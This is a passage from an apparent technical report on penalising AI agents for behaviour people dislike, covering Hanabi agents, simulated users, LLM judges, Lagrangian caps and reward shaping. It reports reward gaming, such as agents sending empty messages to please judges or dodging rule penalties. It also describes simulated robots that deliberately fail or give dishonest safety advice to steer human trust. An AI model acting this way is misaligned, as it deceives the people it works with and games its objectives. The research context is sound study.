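The penalty for these three moves is 0.115, the expected number of complaints. Without the correction, it would be 0.67. This overestimate matters less if developers only want to rank moves, but it matters a lot if they have decided how many points a complaint is worth. Han and colleagues' model overestimates in the same way. Its average output for the original chatbot was 0.022, about 22 times the real rate of hearts.

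The model separated the two kinds of reply fairly well. On 5,000 later conversations, it scored a reply with a heart above one without a heart about 85% of the time. Its average scores for ten versions of the chatbot also correlated at 0.95 with the changes in how many hearts users gave. But the team had not trained any of those versions to get hearts, so the correlation is weak evidence about an agent that has learned to raise the model's score.

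Irritation can build up over several turns, so the model may penalize the wrong move. Han and colleagues studied a related problem, learning from only one labelled reply per message. Developers usually train such models on two replies to the same message, which makes it easier to learn what made one better. Without the second reply, the model's accuracy on an open dataset fell by just 3%. However, the labels in that dataset came from choices between two replies, so the test does not cover irritation left over from earlier turns.

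The model also learns preferences that developers may not want. Han and colleagues' model sometimes gave low scores to appropriate refusals, because users rarely put hearts on refusals. Filtering the training data helped only slightly. The model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it scored farewells highly because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. In Hanabi, a complaint model could similarly learn to penalise good moves that players did not understand.

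Hanabi has much less data for such a model. The games in the 241-person experiment contain perhaps 60,000 AI moves, all from the same eight agents. A newly trained agent will make moves that none of the eight made, and the model's predictions for those moves may be little better than guesses.

### Distance from human play

Another approach needs no complaints, only records of people playing. It assumes that people will accept moves that other people would make. Developers train a model of human players and penalise the agent for choosing differently. The usual measure of the difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two sets of probabilities P and Q over the same moves,

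D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x)),

where the sum runs over all moves x. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and grows as they move apart. It is not symmetric, so developers have to choose which policy goes first.

Suppose people in some position choose evenly between two hints, and an agent always gives the same one. Then D(agent‖human) is log 2, or 0.69, while D(human‖agent) is infinite because the agent never does something that people do half the time. If the agent instead gives each hint 45% of the time and the other 10% of the time makes a discard that no human would make, D(agent‖human) is infinite and D(human‖agent) is only 0.11. Real models rarely give a move a probability of exactly zero, so the infinite values become large but finite.

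*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes the same contrast. D(agent‖human) heavily penalises moves that the human model considers unlikely, and D(human‖agent) penalises dropping moves that it considers likely. For discouraging senseless moves, D(agent‖human) is the more natural choice:

c(h) = D(π_agent(·|h) ‖ π_human(·|h))

Here π(·|h) is the set of probabilities a policy gives to the moves available after history h. *SPACeR* (2025), which trains simulated drivers, uses this direction and also rewards each action by the logarithm of its probability under the human model. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses D(human‖agent) to keep human habits while letting the agent adapt where a new city requires it.

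This penalty changes how agents behave more than how often they succeed. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), driving agents trained with and without it reached their goals about equally well, but only those trained with it stayed close to human driving.

Its typical error is to treat unusual moves as bad ones. The agent receives the same penalty for an excellent move that few people would find as for an equally rare blunder, and almost no penalty for a mistake that people often make, even if it annoys their partners every time.

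### How to build a human-proxy player

A human-proxy player is a program that plays the way people do. It can supply π_human in the formula above, or replace the human in training and test games. Dizdarević and colleagues built theirs in two stages from 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games on the website hanab.live.

The first stage is behavioural cloning, which trains a network to predict the move a person made. The researchers split each game into one sequence per player, containing only what that player could observe. They used a network with memory, so its predictions could depend on the whole game so far. They also randomly swapped the colours so the network would not learn habits tied to a particular colour.

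Clones predict human moves well but play badly once a game reaches unfamiliar situations. In this version of the rules, a third strike reduces the score to zero. The two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games with copies of themselves. The three-player clones, which had less data, did so in 76% and 66%.

In the second stage, the clones improved through reinforcement learning in self-play, with a penalty on D(clone‖player) to keep them close to human play. The two-player proxies reached average scores of 22.6 and 23.0, three to four points more than the clones, and scored zero in at most 0.1% of games. Their play remained fairly human by several measures. Their most likely move matched the person's move 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for the clones, and the person's move was among their top four 95% of the time. They gave hints about as often as people did. In one game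 the team reviewed move by move, 88% of the moves followed the conventions that the site's players use.

In a separate comparison, removing the penalty from training cut the player's accuracy at predicting human moves from 67% to 33%.

The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge uses these proxies as standard test partners. Researchers register an agent in advance, and it plays 1,000 games with the proxies over the internet. The team releases 3,079 human games but keeps the proxies private so that nobody can train an agent against them. In the initial two-player results, the best agent was level 4 of off-belief learning, which uses no human data and averaged 21.0.

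Those results also show that the method needs a lot of data. With only 1,000 human games, the same two-stage training produced an agent that averaged 12.8 with the proxies, while the proxies averaged 22.8 with each other. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), which trained a Hanabi agent to stay close to human play, also lists its method's need for large amounts of human data as the main limitation. It suggests adapting the human model to each player over repeated games, which would help if partners expect different things.

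Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested their proxies with people. All the games they used come from players who share a system of conventions, so the proxies may not predict well what a beginner expects. Siu and colleagues point out that records of people playing with people probably do not show how someone reacts after losing trust in an AI partner, and that they leave out many of the positions a strange partner would create. A human model therefore has little data on those positions, where an acceptability penalty matters most.

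### Simulated users and language-model judges

In conversational tasks, the AI's choices are too varied for developers to list all the bad ones. Developers can instead have a language model act as the human partner, score the interaction, or do both. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes simulated users ranging from cooperative ones with a clear task to vague or emotional ones with a lasting personality.

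*CollabBench* (2026) uses a simulated partner and a judge in two cooperative games, one about fetching household objects and one about cooking. To create varied partners, the researchers gave language models low, medium or high levels of five personality traits and recorded how they played. They grouped similar behaviour, had a language model write a profile for each group, and removed profiles that led to inconsistent play. Another language model then played the human's part according to the remaining profiles.

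At every step, the agent in training produces its reasoning, a message and an action. The reward for the quality of the collaboration has three parts:

r = format + communication + judge's score

The agent gets one point for a correctly formatted step and one for choosing to send its message. The judge adds a score between 0 and 1 for how helpful, trustworthy and empathetic the step was, given the partner's profile. A designer could turn the judge's score into a penalty by setting c = 1 − judge's score.

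Sending any message earns as much reward as a perfect score from the judge, which encourages chatter. The researchers intended the judge's score to discourage empty messages, but they report that models can still send template-like messages with little information, and they call for reward designs that are harder to exploit. They also note that training is slow in the fast-paced cooking game.

Simulated users' main weakness is that they are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 customer-service tasks. On a 0-to-100 index of similarity to people, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Of the messages written by one simulator, GPT-4o, 49% were polite and 1% were short, compared with 15% and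 29% of people's messages. Simulators also used less accusatory language and politely tried another approach more often than people did. The AI agent solved 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

Language models were also lenient judges. GPT-5.1 rated the agent higher than people did, by 55% of the scale for human-likeness and 18% for overall performance. This leniency was uneven, so a penalty based on the judge could be far too small for some of the things that annoy people. If the judge were equally lenient about everything, the agent would learn much the same behaviour, because the ranking of its options would not change.

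More realistic instructions do not necessarily solve the problem. Zhou and colleagues used their findings to write a more lifelike persona for one simulator. Some of its behaviour became more like people's, but its overall index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on 50 tasks.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Simulated users were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a penalty built on them would probably serve those partners worse. Developers may not notice such faults during training. *UserProxyBench* (2026) reports that the most common failure of simulated users is almost invisible in the agent's reward.

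### How the four penalties compare

| Penalty | Coverage | Cost | Ease of gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | Only the listed moves | Very low, apart from expert time for each rule | Easy: the agent can make bad moves that are not on the list |
| Complaint model | Any move similar to those that people have judged | High at first, because people must play and report many games; low afterwards | Fairly easy: the agent can find moves that the model wrongly rates as harmless |
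| Distance from human play | Every move, but measures how unusual it is | Low where large game records exist, otherwise high | Hard: the agent must play like the human model, but can copy common human mistakes |
| Simulated user or judge | Tone and behaviour as well as moves | Little human data, but heavy computation during training | Easy: the agent can please the judge with friendly but empty messages |

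Rules also have a less obvious loophole. A discard counts as dominated only if the agent knows that the card is playable, so two copies in self-play could avoid the penalty by giving each other fewer hints. The lost points would discourage this unless the penalty is too large compared with the score.

For Hanabi, a sensible start would be to combine a rule against dominated moves with a penalty on distance from human play. The rule takes almost no extra work and catches blunders even where the human model is unreliable, while the penalty covers ignored hints and broken conventions that the rule misses. A complaint model would match what people dislike more closely, but it needs many more button presses than anyone has published. In open-ended work such as programming, developers can neither list the bad moves nor easily collect records of good human partners, so they have to rely more on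 complaint models and judges, and need to check both against real users.

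## Combining the penalty with the team's score

Developers have to decide how to weigh the acceptability penalty against the team payoff. They can multiply the penalty by a fixed weight and subtract the result from the payoff, as Siu and colleagues propose, or they can set a limit on the penalty and maximise the payoff within that limit.

### The weighted sum

The table shows four invented Hanabi policies. The penalty is the average number of complaints per game, and the last three columns give the reward, which is the score minus λ times the penalty.

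| Policy | Score | Complaints | Reward at λ = 0.25 | Reward at λ = 1 | Reward at λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 4 | 19 | 16 | 12 |
| D | 19 | 3 | 18.25 | 16 | 13 |
| B | 18.5 | 1 | 18.25 | 17.5 | 16.5 |
| C | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 | 17 |

Training favours the policy with the highest reward. A and B have equal rewards when 20 − 4λ = 18.5 − λ, which gives λ = 0.5. B and C have equal rewards when 18.5 − λ = 17, which gives λ = 1.5. So A has the highest reward when λ is below 0.5, B when it is between 0.5 and 1.5, and C when it is above 1.5.

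No value of λ makes D the best policy, because D beats A only when λ is above 1 and beats B only when λ is below 0.25. D is still on the Pareto front, the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. A scores higher than D but draws more complaints, while B and C draw fewer complaints but score lower.

A graph of score against complaints shows why. The straight line from B to A passes through 19.5 points at three complaints, and D lies below it with 19. A weighted sum can only select policies where the front bulges outwards, so it never selects one in a dent, such as D.

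The example also shows that an agent can respond unevenly to λ. Raising λ from 0.6 to 1.4 changes nothing, while raising it from 0.45 to 0.55 cuts complaints from four to one. A developer who tries only a few values could easily conclude that λ hardly matters.

If training finds the best policy for the reward, the penalty lowers the team's score by at most λ points per complaint avoided. If the loss were larger, the original policy would have earned a higher reward. At λ = 1, moving from A to B avoids three complaints and lowers the score by 1.5 points, which is within the limit of 3.

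### A cap on complaints

With a cap, developers choose the highest-scoring policy among those that draw no more than d complaints per game. A cap of 3 selects D, which no weighted sum could select. A cap of 0 selects C, a cap of 1 or 2 selects B, and a cap of 4 or more selects A.

Caps are easier to discuss with people who will use the system, because "no more than one complaint per game" probably means more to a player than "each complaint subtracts 0.7 points." But a cap gives the agent no reason to reduce complaints further once it is within the limit. That makes sense for some safety requirements, where a robot that stays below the allowed force is safe enough. Irritation probably has no such threshold. Under a cap of 3, the agent plays like D, even though many partners would give up half a point to have two fewer complaints, which is what they would get if it played like B.

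### Adjusting λ during training

A training program can't list every possible policy and strike out those above the cap. The usual solution comes from safe reinforcement learning, which trains robots and other agents to do a task while limiting collisions or similar costs. It turns the cap back into a weighted sum:

L = score − λ × (complaints − d)

The agent changes its policy to increase L, and the program meanwhile adjusts λ, which in this role is a Lagrange multiplier. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, part of the documentation for a software library, gives the basic rule:

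new λ = max(λ + η × (complaints − d), 0)

Here η is the step size. Complaints above the cap raise λ and complaints below it lower λ, but never to less than zero.

Suppose the cap is 3, λ starts at 0, η is 0.1, and the agent switches at once to the best policy for the current λ. It begins with A, which draws four complaints, one over the cap, so λ rises by 0.1 at each update. Once λ passes 0.5, the agent switches to B. B draws one complaint, two under the cap, so λ drops by 0.2 and the agent goes back to A. Over many updates, the agent uses A two-thirds of the time and B one-third, averaging 3 complaints and 19.5 points.

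In theory, this mixture beats D, because it scores half a point more and draws the same number of complaints. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025) cites a proof that a multiplier can in principle solve the capped problem exactly, though the solution may involve chance, such as playing like A in two games out of three. A human partner might well prefer D, because an agent that changes its style from game to game is harder to predict, and one of the six statements in the Hanabi teamwork rating is about predictability. Developers who stop training at an arbitrary moment also end up with either A or B rather than the mixture, and A breaks the cap.

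Real agents change gradually instead of jumping between policies, but λ still tends to swing. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, attribute the swings to the basic rule, which adjusts λ using only the accumulated excess over the cap. By the time λ has grown large enough, the agent has broken the limit for a while, and λ then stays high for too long. Their rule also uses the size of the current excess and how quickly the cost is rising, which dampens the swings. They also make the method insensitive to the scales of reward and cost, which is useful when reward is measured in game points and cost in complaints.

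*Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points to another source of instability, which remains even when the cost is known exactly. For a fixed policy, L is linear in λ, so the value of λ that minimises L is zero if the policy's cost is below the cap and as large as possible if it is above. Adding a term that grows with the square of λ makes the minimising value change continuously with the cost.

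Whichever rule they use, developers must still choose settings. OmniSafe warns that a large starting value or step size for λ can leave the agent with a low reward, and that small ones can let it break the limit.

Spoor and colleagues measured how much the choice of λ matters on eight simulated robot tasks. For each task, they trained agents with 25 fixed values of λ between 0.1 and 10, repeating each run ten times, and plotted the resulting rewards and costs to trace the Pareto front. The best λ differed greatly between tasks, as did the slope of the front, which is the reward lost per unit of cost removed. In the navigation task Goal, tightening the cost cap from 25 to 10 reduced the reward under the best fixed λ from 23.8 to 5.8. In the Circle task, the same change reduced it only from 45.2 to 43.4.

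Spoor and colleagues also compared the basic rule with the damped rule from Stooke and colleagues, and neither was consistently better. In Goal with a cap of 10, the basic rule ended at a cost of 9.1 and the damped rule at 27.5. In an object-pushing task with a cap of 25, the damped rule had both the higher reward and the lower cost. Spoor and colleagues reported the damped rule with only one group of settings, so better tuning might have helped it. Still, their results show that an automatic λ can leave the finished agent over the cap, which is a reason to check the agent's cost after training.

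Some methods don't use λ. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, includes a method that improves the reward while the estimated cost is within the limit and reduces the cost when it's over the limit. Agents for the video game Honor of Kings have switched between task goals and human goals in a loosely similar way.

### Potential-based shaping

Developers often add rewards just to help an agent learn faster. A robot that earns points only on reaching a distant goal may wander for a long time before it earns any, so developers give it small rewards along the way. Such rewards are easy to get wrong. The lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) describe a 1998 experiment in which a simulated cyclist earned rewards for riding towards a goal and lost nothing for riding away. It learned to ride in circles near the starting point.

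Klassen reduces the problem to a row of positions. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. If it also gets a bonus of 3 for each step forward, it gains a net 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back. It can therefore go back and forth indefinitely, gaining 1 point per round trip.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, gave the general solution. Developers assign every state s a score Φ(s), its potential, and for a move from state s to state s′ they add

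F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example, the potentials of the positions are 0, 3, 6 and 9, and γ is 1. A step forward still earns the bonus of 3, but a step back now costs an extra 3, so a round trip loses 2 points, exactly as it did without any shaping.

The same cancellation happens over any sequence of moves. Over three moves, the discounted shaping rewards are

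(γΦ₂ − Φ₁) + γ(γΦ₃ − Φ₂) + γ²(γΦ₄ − Φ₃) = γ³Φ₄ − Φ₁

Only the first and last potentials remain. If the task goes on forever and γ is below 1, the last term shrinks to zero, and the total is −Φ₁ whatever the agent does. Every policy's return changes by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. This is the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, which also covers near-optimal policies.

Conversely, according to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some tasks, unless the designer knows more about how the task works. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends this result to cases where the designer has certain kinds of knowledge. For tasks with several players, *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based shaping leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged,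 meaning the combinations of policies in which no player can gain by changing only their own policy.

An acceptability penalty is supposed to change which policy is best, and potential-based shaping can't do that in an endless task. Suppose the potential is minus one for each complaint so far, and γ = 0.9. A complaint immediately lowers the agent's reward by 0.9. On every later turn, the unchanged potential of −1 adds 0.9 × (−1) − (−1) = 0.1. Discounted to the moment of the complaint, these additions total 0.1 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.9, which cancels the penalty. Multiplying the potential by a larger λ scales the penalty and the later additions equally, so they still cancel.

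Wiewiora explains in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several learning algorithms, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with different guesses about how valuable each action is. Good guesses speed up learning, and experience eventually replaces them. Ng and colleagues report that shaping substantially reduced learning time.

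Another way to keep learning aids from affecting the final policy is to turn them off. In *BCR-DRL*, Hao, Nakisa and colleagues (2024) trained agents for Overcooked, a game in which two players cook soup together and earn points only when they serve it. They added two rewards for exploration and removed them after 100 to 300 rounds of training, depending on the kitchen. In one kitchen, learning levelled off after about 130 rounds instead of 210. In another, keeping the extra rewards for 150 rounds instead of 100 made the agent worse. The agents' partners were all computer models of people. An acceptability penalty, however, has to stay on until training ends, because further training without it can undo the habits it encouraged.

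### Robots that plan around trust

Robotics researchers had already encountered a conflict between task reward and a partner's opinion, though their work concerned trust rather than complaints. In *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018), a person and a robot arm cleared a table holding three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or step in and move the object themselves. The robot earned the team 1 point for a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If the person stepped in, the team got nothing. The team would lose 4 points if the robot dropped the can and 9 if it dropped the glass.

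The researchers used the choices and trust ratings of 222 people online to model how trust changes after each success or failure and how it affects a person's decision to step in. The robot can't observe trust, so it has to estimate it from what the person does. Its reward contains only the points, but its plan takes trust into account because a person who distrusts the robot won't let it touch the glass.

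The researchers compared this robot with one whose plan ignored trust, in an online experiment with 201 people and a laboratory experiment with 20. Neither robot dropped anything. The trust-aware robot started with the bottles and left the glass until last, while the other began with the glass. Teams with the trust-aware robot earned significantly more in both experiments, and people stepped in to save the glass 31% less often online and 71% less often in the laboratory. Average trust did not differ significantly, so the gain came from the order of the moves.

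The conflict appeared when the researchers simulated a robot that would drop the glass nine times out of ten and could also fail on purpose. To earn the most points, it first reached for the can to test the person's trust. If the person let it continue, it deliberately failed with the bottles so the person would trust it less and rescue the glass. This plan averaged −1.36 points over 10,000 simulated runs, compared with −1.65 for a plan that maximised trust. The simulated people followed the model learned from real ones, but people can judge without a simulation how they would feel about a robot that drops bottles to make them trust it less.

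*When To Seek Help* (2024), a later study with people, also found an advantage in planning around trust. A robot could try to collect objects on its own or ask its human supervisor for help. The researchers fitted a model of trust to one experiment and tested the resulting policy in another, where it performed better than the best policy that ignored trust. They also estimated that asking for help with difficult objects can increase trust.

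These experiments suggest that the team payoff alone can teach an agent some consideration, as long as its training partner reacts to bad behaviour as a person would, such as by losing patience. A self-play partner never does this. But even with a realistic partner, the agent learns to consider the person's opinion only as far as it affects the payoff, and sometimes a lower opinion leads to a higher payoff.

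Guo, Shi and Yang (2021), in *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction*, simulated a more troubling case. A robot and a person search 15 sites for threats. The robot scans each site first and recommends whether the person should wear heavy protective gear. Wearing the gear takes time, but going without it risks injury. Under the "reverse psychology" behaviour, the simulated person follows the advice with a probability equal to their trust in the robot, and otherwise does the opposite.

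Under the paper's scoring, at a site with a 6% chance of a threat, the team loses about 12 points on average if the person goes without gear and 51 if the person wears it. If trust is 30% and the robot honestly advises against gear, the person wears it anyway 70% of the time, and the expected loss is 39 points. If the robot dishonestly recommends gear, the person usually goes without it, and the expected loss is 24. A robot that maximises the task reward therefore gives bad advice. This lowers trust further, which makes the person more likely to do the opposite of what the robot recommends at the next site.

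To prevent this, the researchers added a reward for advice that turned out to be right:

R(k) = task reward + λ(k) × [1 if the advice at site k was right, otherwise 0]

They let λ(k) fall from about 30 points at the first site to less than 0.1 at the last, so that the robot would build trust early and concentrate on the task later. When the simulated person's trust started at one-third, this schedule increased final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 and raised the average cost of a mission from 768 to 833. When trust started at two-thirds, the cost rose only from 798 to 801.

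The reward for good advice could also improve the team's score. In some runs, the robot expected reverse psychology, but the simulated person ignored advice they didn't trust. When trust started low in these runs, the extra reward reduced the mission cost from 809 to 763. It partly protected the team from the robot's wrong idea of its partner, which gives even developers who care only about the score a reason to use an acceptability penalty. The manipulation depends on the assumption of reverse psychology, since the robot did not manipulate the person when it expected them to ignore distrusted advice. The evidence the researchers cite for reverse psychology comes from interactions between people.

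A falling λ makes sense where a partner's opinion forms early. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) describes a related planner by another group that adjusts the balance according to the level of trust. It chooses trustworthy but inferior plans while trust is low, and the plans with the highest reward once trust is high enough.

### A limit on the loss in task reward

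The 2021 formula did not specify how large the reward for trust should be. In *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction*, Guo, Yang and Shi (2023) addressed this by letting the designer choose ε, the largest acceptable loss in task reward. They used potential-based shaping, which would not change the best policy in an endless task but can change it in theirs, which ends after N rounds.

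At the end of the task, the refunds stop. The shaping rewards add up to

γᴺ × Φ(final state) − Φ(first state)

Every policy starts from the same state, so only a bonus on the final state remains. If the potential rises with trust, the robot gets a bonus for finishing with high trust.

Let π\* be the policy that earns the most task reward, and π′ the policy that earns the most when the bonus is included. Let V(π) be the expected task reward of a policy and B(π) its expected bonus, γᴺ times the expected potential of the final state. Since π′ is best with the bonus included,

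V(π′) + B(π′) ≥ V(π\*) + B(π\*)

Rearranging gives

V(π\*) − V(π′) ≤ B(π′) − B(π\*)

The left side is the task reward the robot gives up, and the right side is the extra bonus it gets in return. If the designer chooses potentials so that the bonus can never vary by more than ε, the robot can't lose more than ε of task reward. Because π\* already has the highest task reward, the left side can't be negative, so the bonus can't fall.

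To apply this, Guo and colleagues track two totals, α for good experiences with the robot and β for bad ones, and define expected trust as α/(α + β). Each correct recommendation adds a fixed amount w to α, and each wrong one adds a fixed amount to β. They make the potential proportional to α and as steep as the limit allows:

Φ = ε × α / (γᴺ × N × w)

Putting this into the bonus formula gives ε times the share of recommendations that were correct, plus a constant. A robot that is always right gets a bonus ε higher than one that is always wrong. The method therefore amounts to a weighted sum in which the penalty is the share of wrong recommendations and ε is the acceptability weight.

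The guarantee holds for any penalty with a known range, with or without the potentials. The reasoning is the same as in the four-policy example, where the loss was at most λ points per complaint avoided. If a complaint penalty can't exceed 10 per game, setting λ to 0.2 ensures that the robot gives up at most 2 points a game. The potentials spread the bonus over the rounds, so the robot gets feedback after every recommendation.

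The researchers tested the method in a simulated search-and-rescue mission with the same protective gear, costs and reverse psychology as in 2021. They worked out the best advice for many starting levels of trust at the first site, where the robot estimated a 6% chance of a threat. With ε = 0, the robot gave honest advice when trust was above about one half and misleading advice when it was below. With ε = 30, it also gave honest advice at somewhat lower levels of trust, and with ε = 300, it did so at most levels. The loss in task reward stayed within ε each time.

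An allowance of 300 is generous, given that the total loss for an entire 15-site mission in the 2021 simulations was between about 700 and 880 points. The result is less impressive for allowances this large, because a designer who will accept almost any loss can get honest advice without a clever formula.

The tests used only a simulated person, who followed the exact rule that the robot used for planning, and the robot knew in advance how much each success and failure would change that person's trust. With a real partner, the robot would have to estimate both the rule and the changes in trust, and neither guarantee would hold if it misjudged the person's reactions. In the model, trust depends only on whether the advice matched what was found at the site, but a real person might forgive a reasonable warning about a threat that wasn't there, or resent correct advice that came across as arrogant.

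### Penalties per move and per game

Developers can subtract the penalty after each offending move or subtract the total at the end of the game. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones (γ = 1) and the total is just the sum of the per-move penalties, any given policy earns the same return under both versions, so the best policy is also the same. The versions differ in how easily an agent can learn from them. In a typical two-player Hanabi game, the AI makes about 33 moves. A penalty right after a discard shows the agent which move caused it, while a total of −2 at the end could have come from any of those moves.

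Discounting can unintentionally change the penalty's weight, λ. Suppose a programming agent receives its whole payoff at the end of a 66-step session, and γ is 0.99. At the start of the session, the payoff counts for only about half its value, but a penalty on the first step counts in full. The effective λ is therefore about twice as high at the start of the session as at the end.

Sums over moves also depend on how long the game lasts. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot with an extra reward for getting the ball, which can add up until it outweighs the reward for scoring goals. With penalties, an agent that risks one on every turn can reduce the total by ending the game early, which in Hanabi would take three deliberate strikes. The points lost by stopping early normally deter this, but not if λ is very large. Penalising the share of bad moves instead of their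 number removes this incentive, but the agent can then lower its penalty by adding harmless moves.

*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* contrasts direct rewards, which give an agent the current state's score at every step, with potential-based rewards, which give it the increase in that score. A robot with a direct reward for trust could collect more reward by dragging out the task, because it would receive the reward again on every turn. If it were rewarded for increases in trust instead, it would gain nothing by waiting.

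A penalty at the end of the game can account for things that a sum over moves can't. For example, the third ignored hint may annoy a partner far more than the first, and questionnaire results like the Hanabi teamwork rating are only available once the games are over. To make such a penalty easier to learn from, developers could combine it with potential-based shaping. The potential would be a running prediction of the final penalty, with the sign reversed, and would be zero once a game ends. The agent would then get an early signal when a move makes a bad rating more likely, and the shaping wouldn't change which policy is best.

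A cap can apply to the average across games or to each game. A single λ normally controls the average, so some games can still be very bad. An agent that draws ten complaints in one game and none in the next nine meets an average cap of one per game, but the person who played the bad game may not come back. In *Saute RL* (2022), a simulated car trained with the damped rule for λ had an average cost of 13.7 per episode during training, but a tenth of the episodes had a cost of 48 or more, and one in a hundred had a cost of at least 83. With the paper's own method, the agent can see how much of its allowance remains in the current episode. This reduced the average cost to 0.2, and at least 99% of the episodes had no cost.

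An agent can also use up its allowance in one kind of situation, for example by playing considerately until the last few turns and then ignoring every hint. A separate λ for each state would prevent this. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a neural network can learn these values, but this makes the swings in λ worse, because adjusting the network for one state changes its output for others.

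## Setting the weight from human data

Developers need to set the acceptability weight λ from human data instead of guessing. Siu and colleagues suggest that the regressions from their 241-person study could inform the choice, but they don't give a formula. Most of the regressions have a slope, which is the change in the teamwork rating that goes with one more unit of a measure. Dividing one measure's slope by another's gives the number of units of the second measure that go with the same change in rating as one unit of the first.

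### Regression slopes as exchange rates

When RandomBot is excluded from the data, each additional percentage point of turns on which an agent discards a card known to be playable is associated with a teamwork rating 9.03 points lower. Each additional game point scored with the human partner is associated with a rating 0.204 points higher. One percentage point of these discards therefore corresponds to the same rating difference as 9.03 / 0.204 = 44 game points, in a game with a maximum score of 25. When RandomBot is included, the slopes are 2.54 and 0.365, and the ratio is about 7.

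The price also depends on which score goes into the division:

| Score used | Price without RandomBot (game points) | Price with RandomBot (game points) |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 44 | 7 |
| Self-play score | 8.6 | 5.5 |
| Cross-play score, partners trained by the same method | 5.5 | – |
| Cross-play score, partners of other kinds | 83* | 4.2 |

*The slope for this score is not significantly different from zero.

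The slope with RandomBot has the wrong sign for the other dominated move, playing a card known to be unplayable. An agent trained on that slope would earn the equivalent of 18 game points for every percentage point of turns it spent on such plays.

One cause of these strange figures is the floor effect, since every agent except RandomBot made bad discards on at most 0.5% of its turns. Across that range, the fitted rating falls by about 4.5 points. It rises by about 5.1 points as the score goes from 0 to a perfect 25, so the two measures had similar effects over the values that occurred. The figure of 44 comes from extending the discard line to a full percentage point, twice as far as the data go. Including RandomBot, which made bad discards on 4.1% of its turns, extends the range about eightfold and makes the line much flatter.

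Separate regressions would give the wrong weight even with a wider range. Suppose that each game point by itself raises the rating by 0.5 and each percentage point of bad discards by itself lowers it by 1, so the correct weight is 2 game points per percentage point of bad discards. Suppose also that agents with one more percentage point of bad discards score 4 points lower. A regression on discards alone then gives a slope of −1 − 0.5 × 4 = −3, because it includes the effect of the lost points. A reward that combines this slope with the score penalizes the agent twice for the same lost points.

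Siu and colleagues considered two standard remedies for measures that rise and fall together. One drops overlapping measures, which would have prevented them from studying each measure. The other, ridge regression, shrinks large coefficients, but they saw no clear way to decide how much to shrink them. Without shrinkage, their coefficients for dominated moves were 10 to 100 times as large as those for other significant factors. Neither remedy would add agents, and a regression on averages from seven agents can estimate at most six slopes and a baseline, too few for their ten AI-only measures.

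Luck raises the weight further, because random variation in a measure flattens its slope. It affects a participant's score from three games much more than a discard rate averaged over many.

### From a frequency to a penalty per move

During training, the program subtracts a penalty each time the agent makes a bad discard, so developers have to convert a weight on frequency into a penalty per move. If the agent makes T moves in a game, one discard raises its frequency by 100/T percentage points:

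penalty per discard = price of a percentage point × 100 / T

At about 33 moves per game, one discard is 3 percentage points. It would count as a loss of about 134 game points at the exchange rate without RandomBot and 21 at the rate with it. Longer games barely change this. *Is Vanilla Policy Gradient Overlooked?* (2022) proves that a perfect two-player game can't last more than 71 turns, so one agent makes at most 36 moves. At 36 moves, a discard would still count as a loss of at least 123 or 19 points.

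With a penalty of 134 points, training would reward an agent for giving up five perfect games to avoid one discard. It would also strongly reward the loophole of exchanging fewer hints.

The conversion also suggests that the slope measures more than the effect of bad discards. At 33 moves per game, an agent with a rate of 0.5% makes one bad discard about every six games. Participants based their ratings on three games, so many probably never saw one. Yet the line predicts they would rate this agent 4.5 points lower than one that never makes such discards. Most of that difference probably comes from other things the agents did. Siu and colleagues write that one more percentage point of these discards "causes" a 9-point drop, but a comparison between existing agents can't establish causation.

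### Letting people choose between partners

Developers can get λ more directly by having people play with two partners, X and Y, and choose which one to keep. If Δscore is the score with X minus the score with Y, and Δcomplaints is the same difference for complaints, the model of the choice is

P(prefer X) = σ(a × Δscore − b × Δcomplaints)

The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability, and zero becomes 50%. Logistic regression finds the values of a and b that best fit the choices. A person is indifferent when a × Δscore = b × Δcomplaints, so one complaint is worth b/a game points, and λ = b/a.

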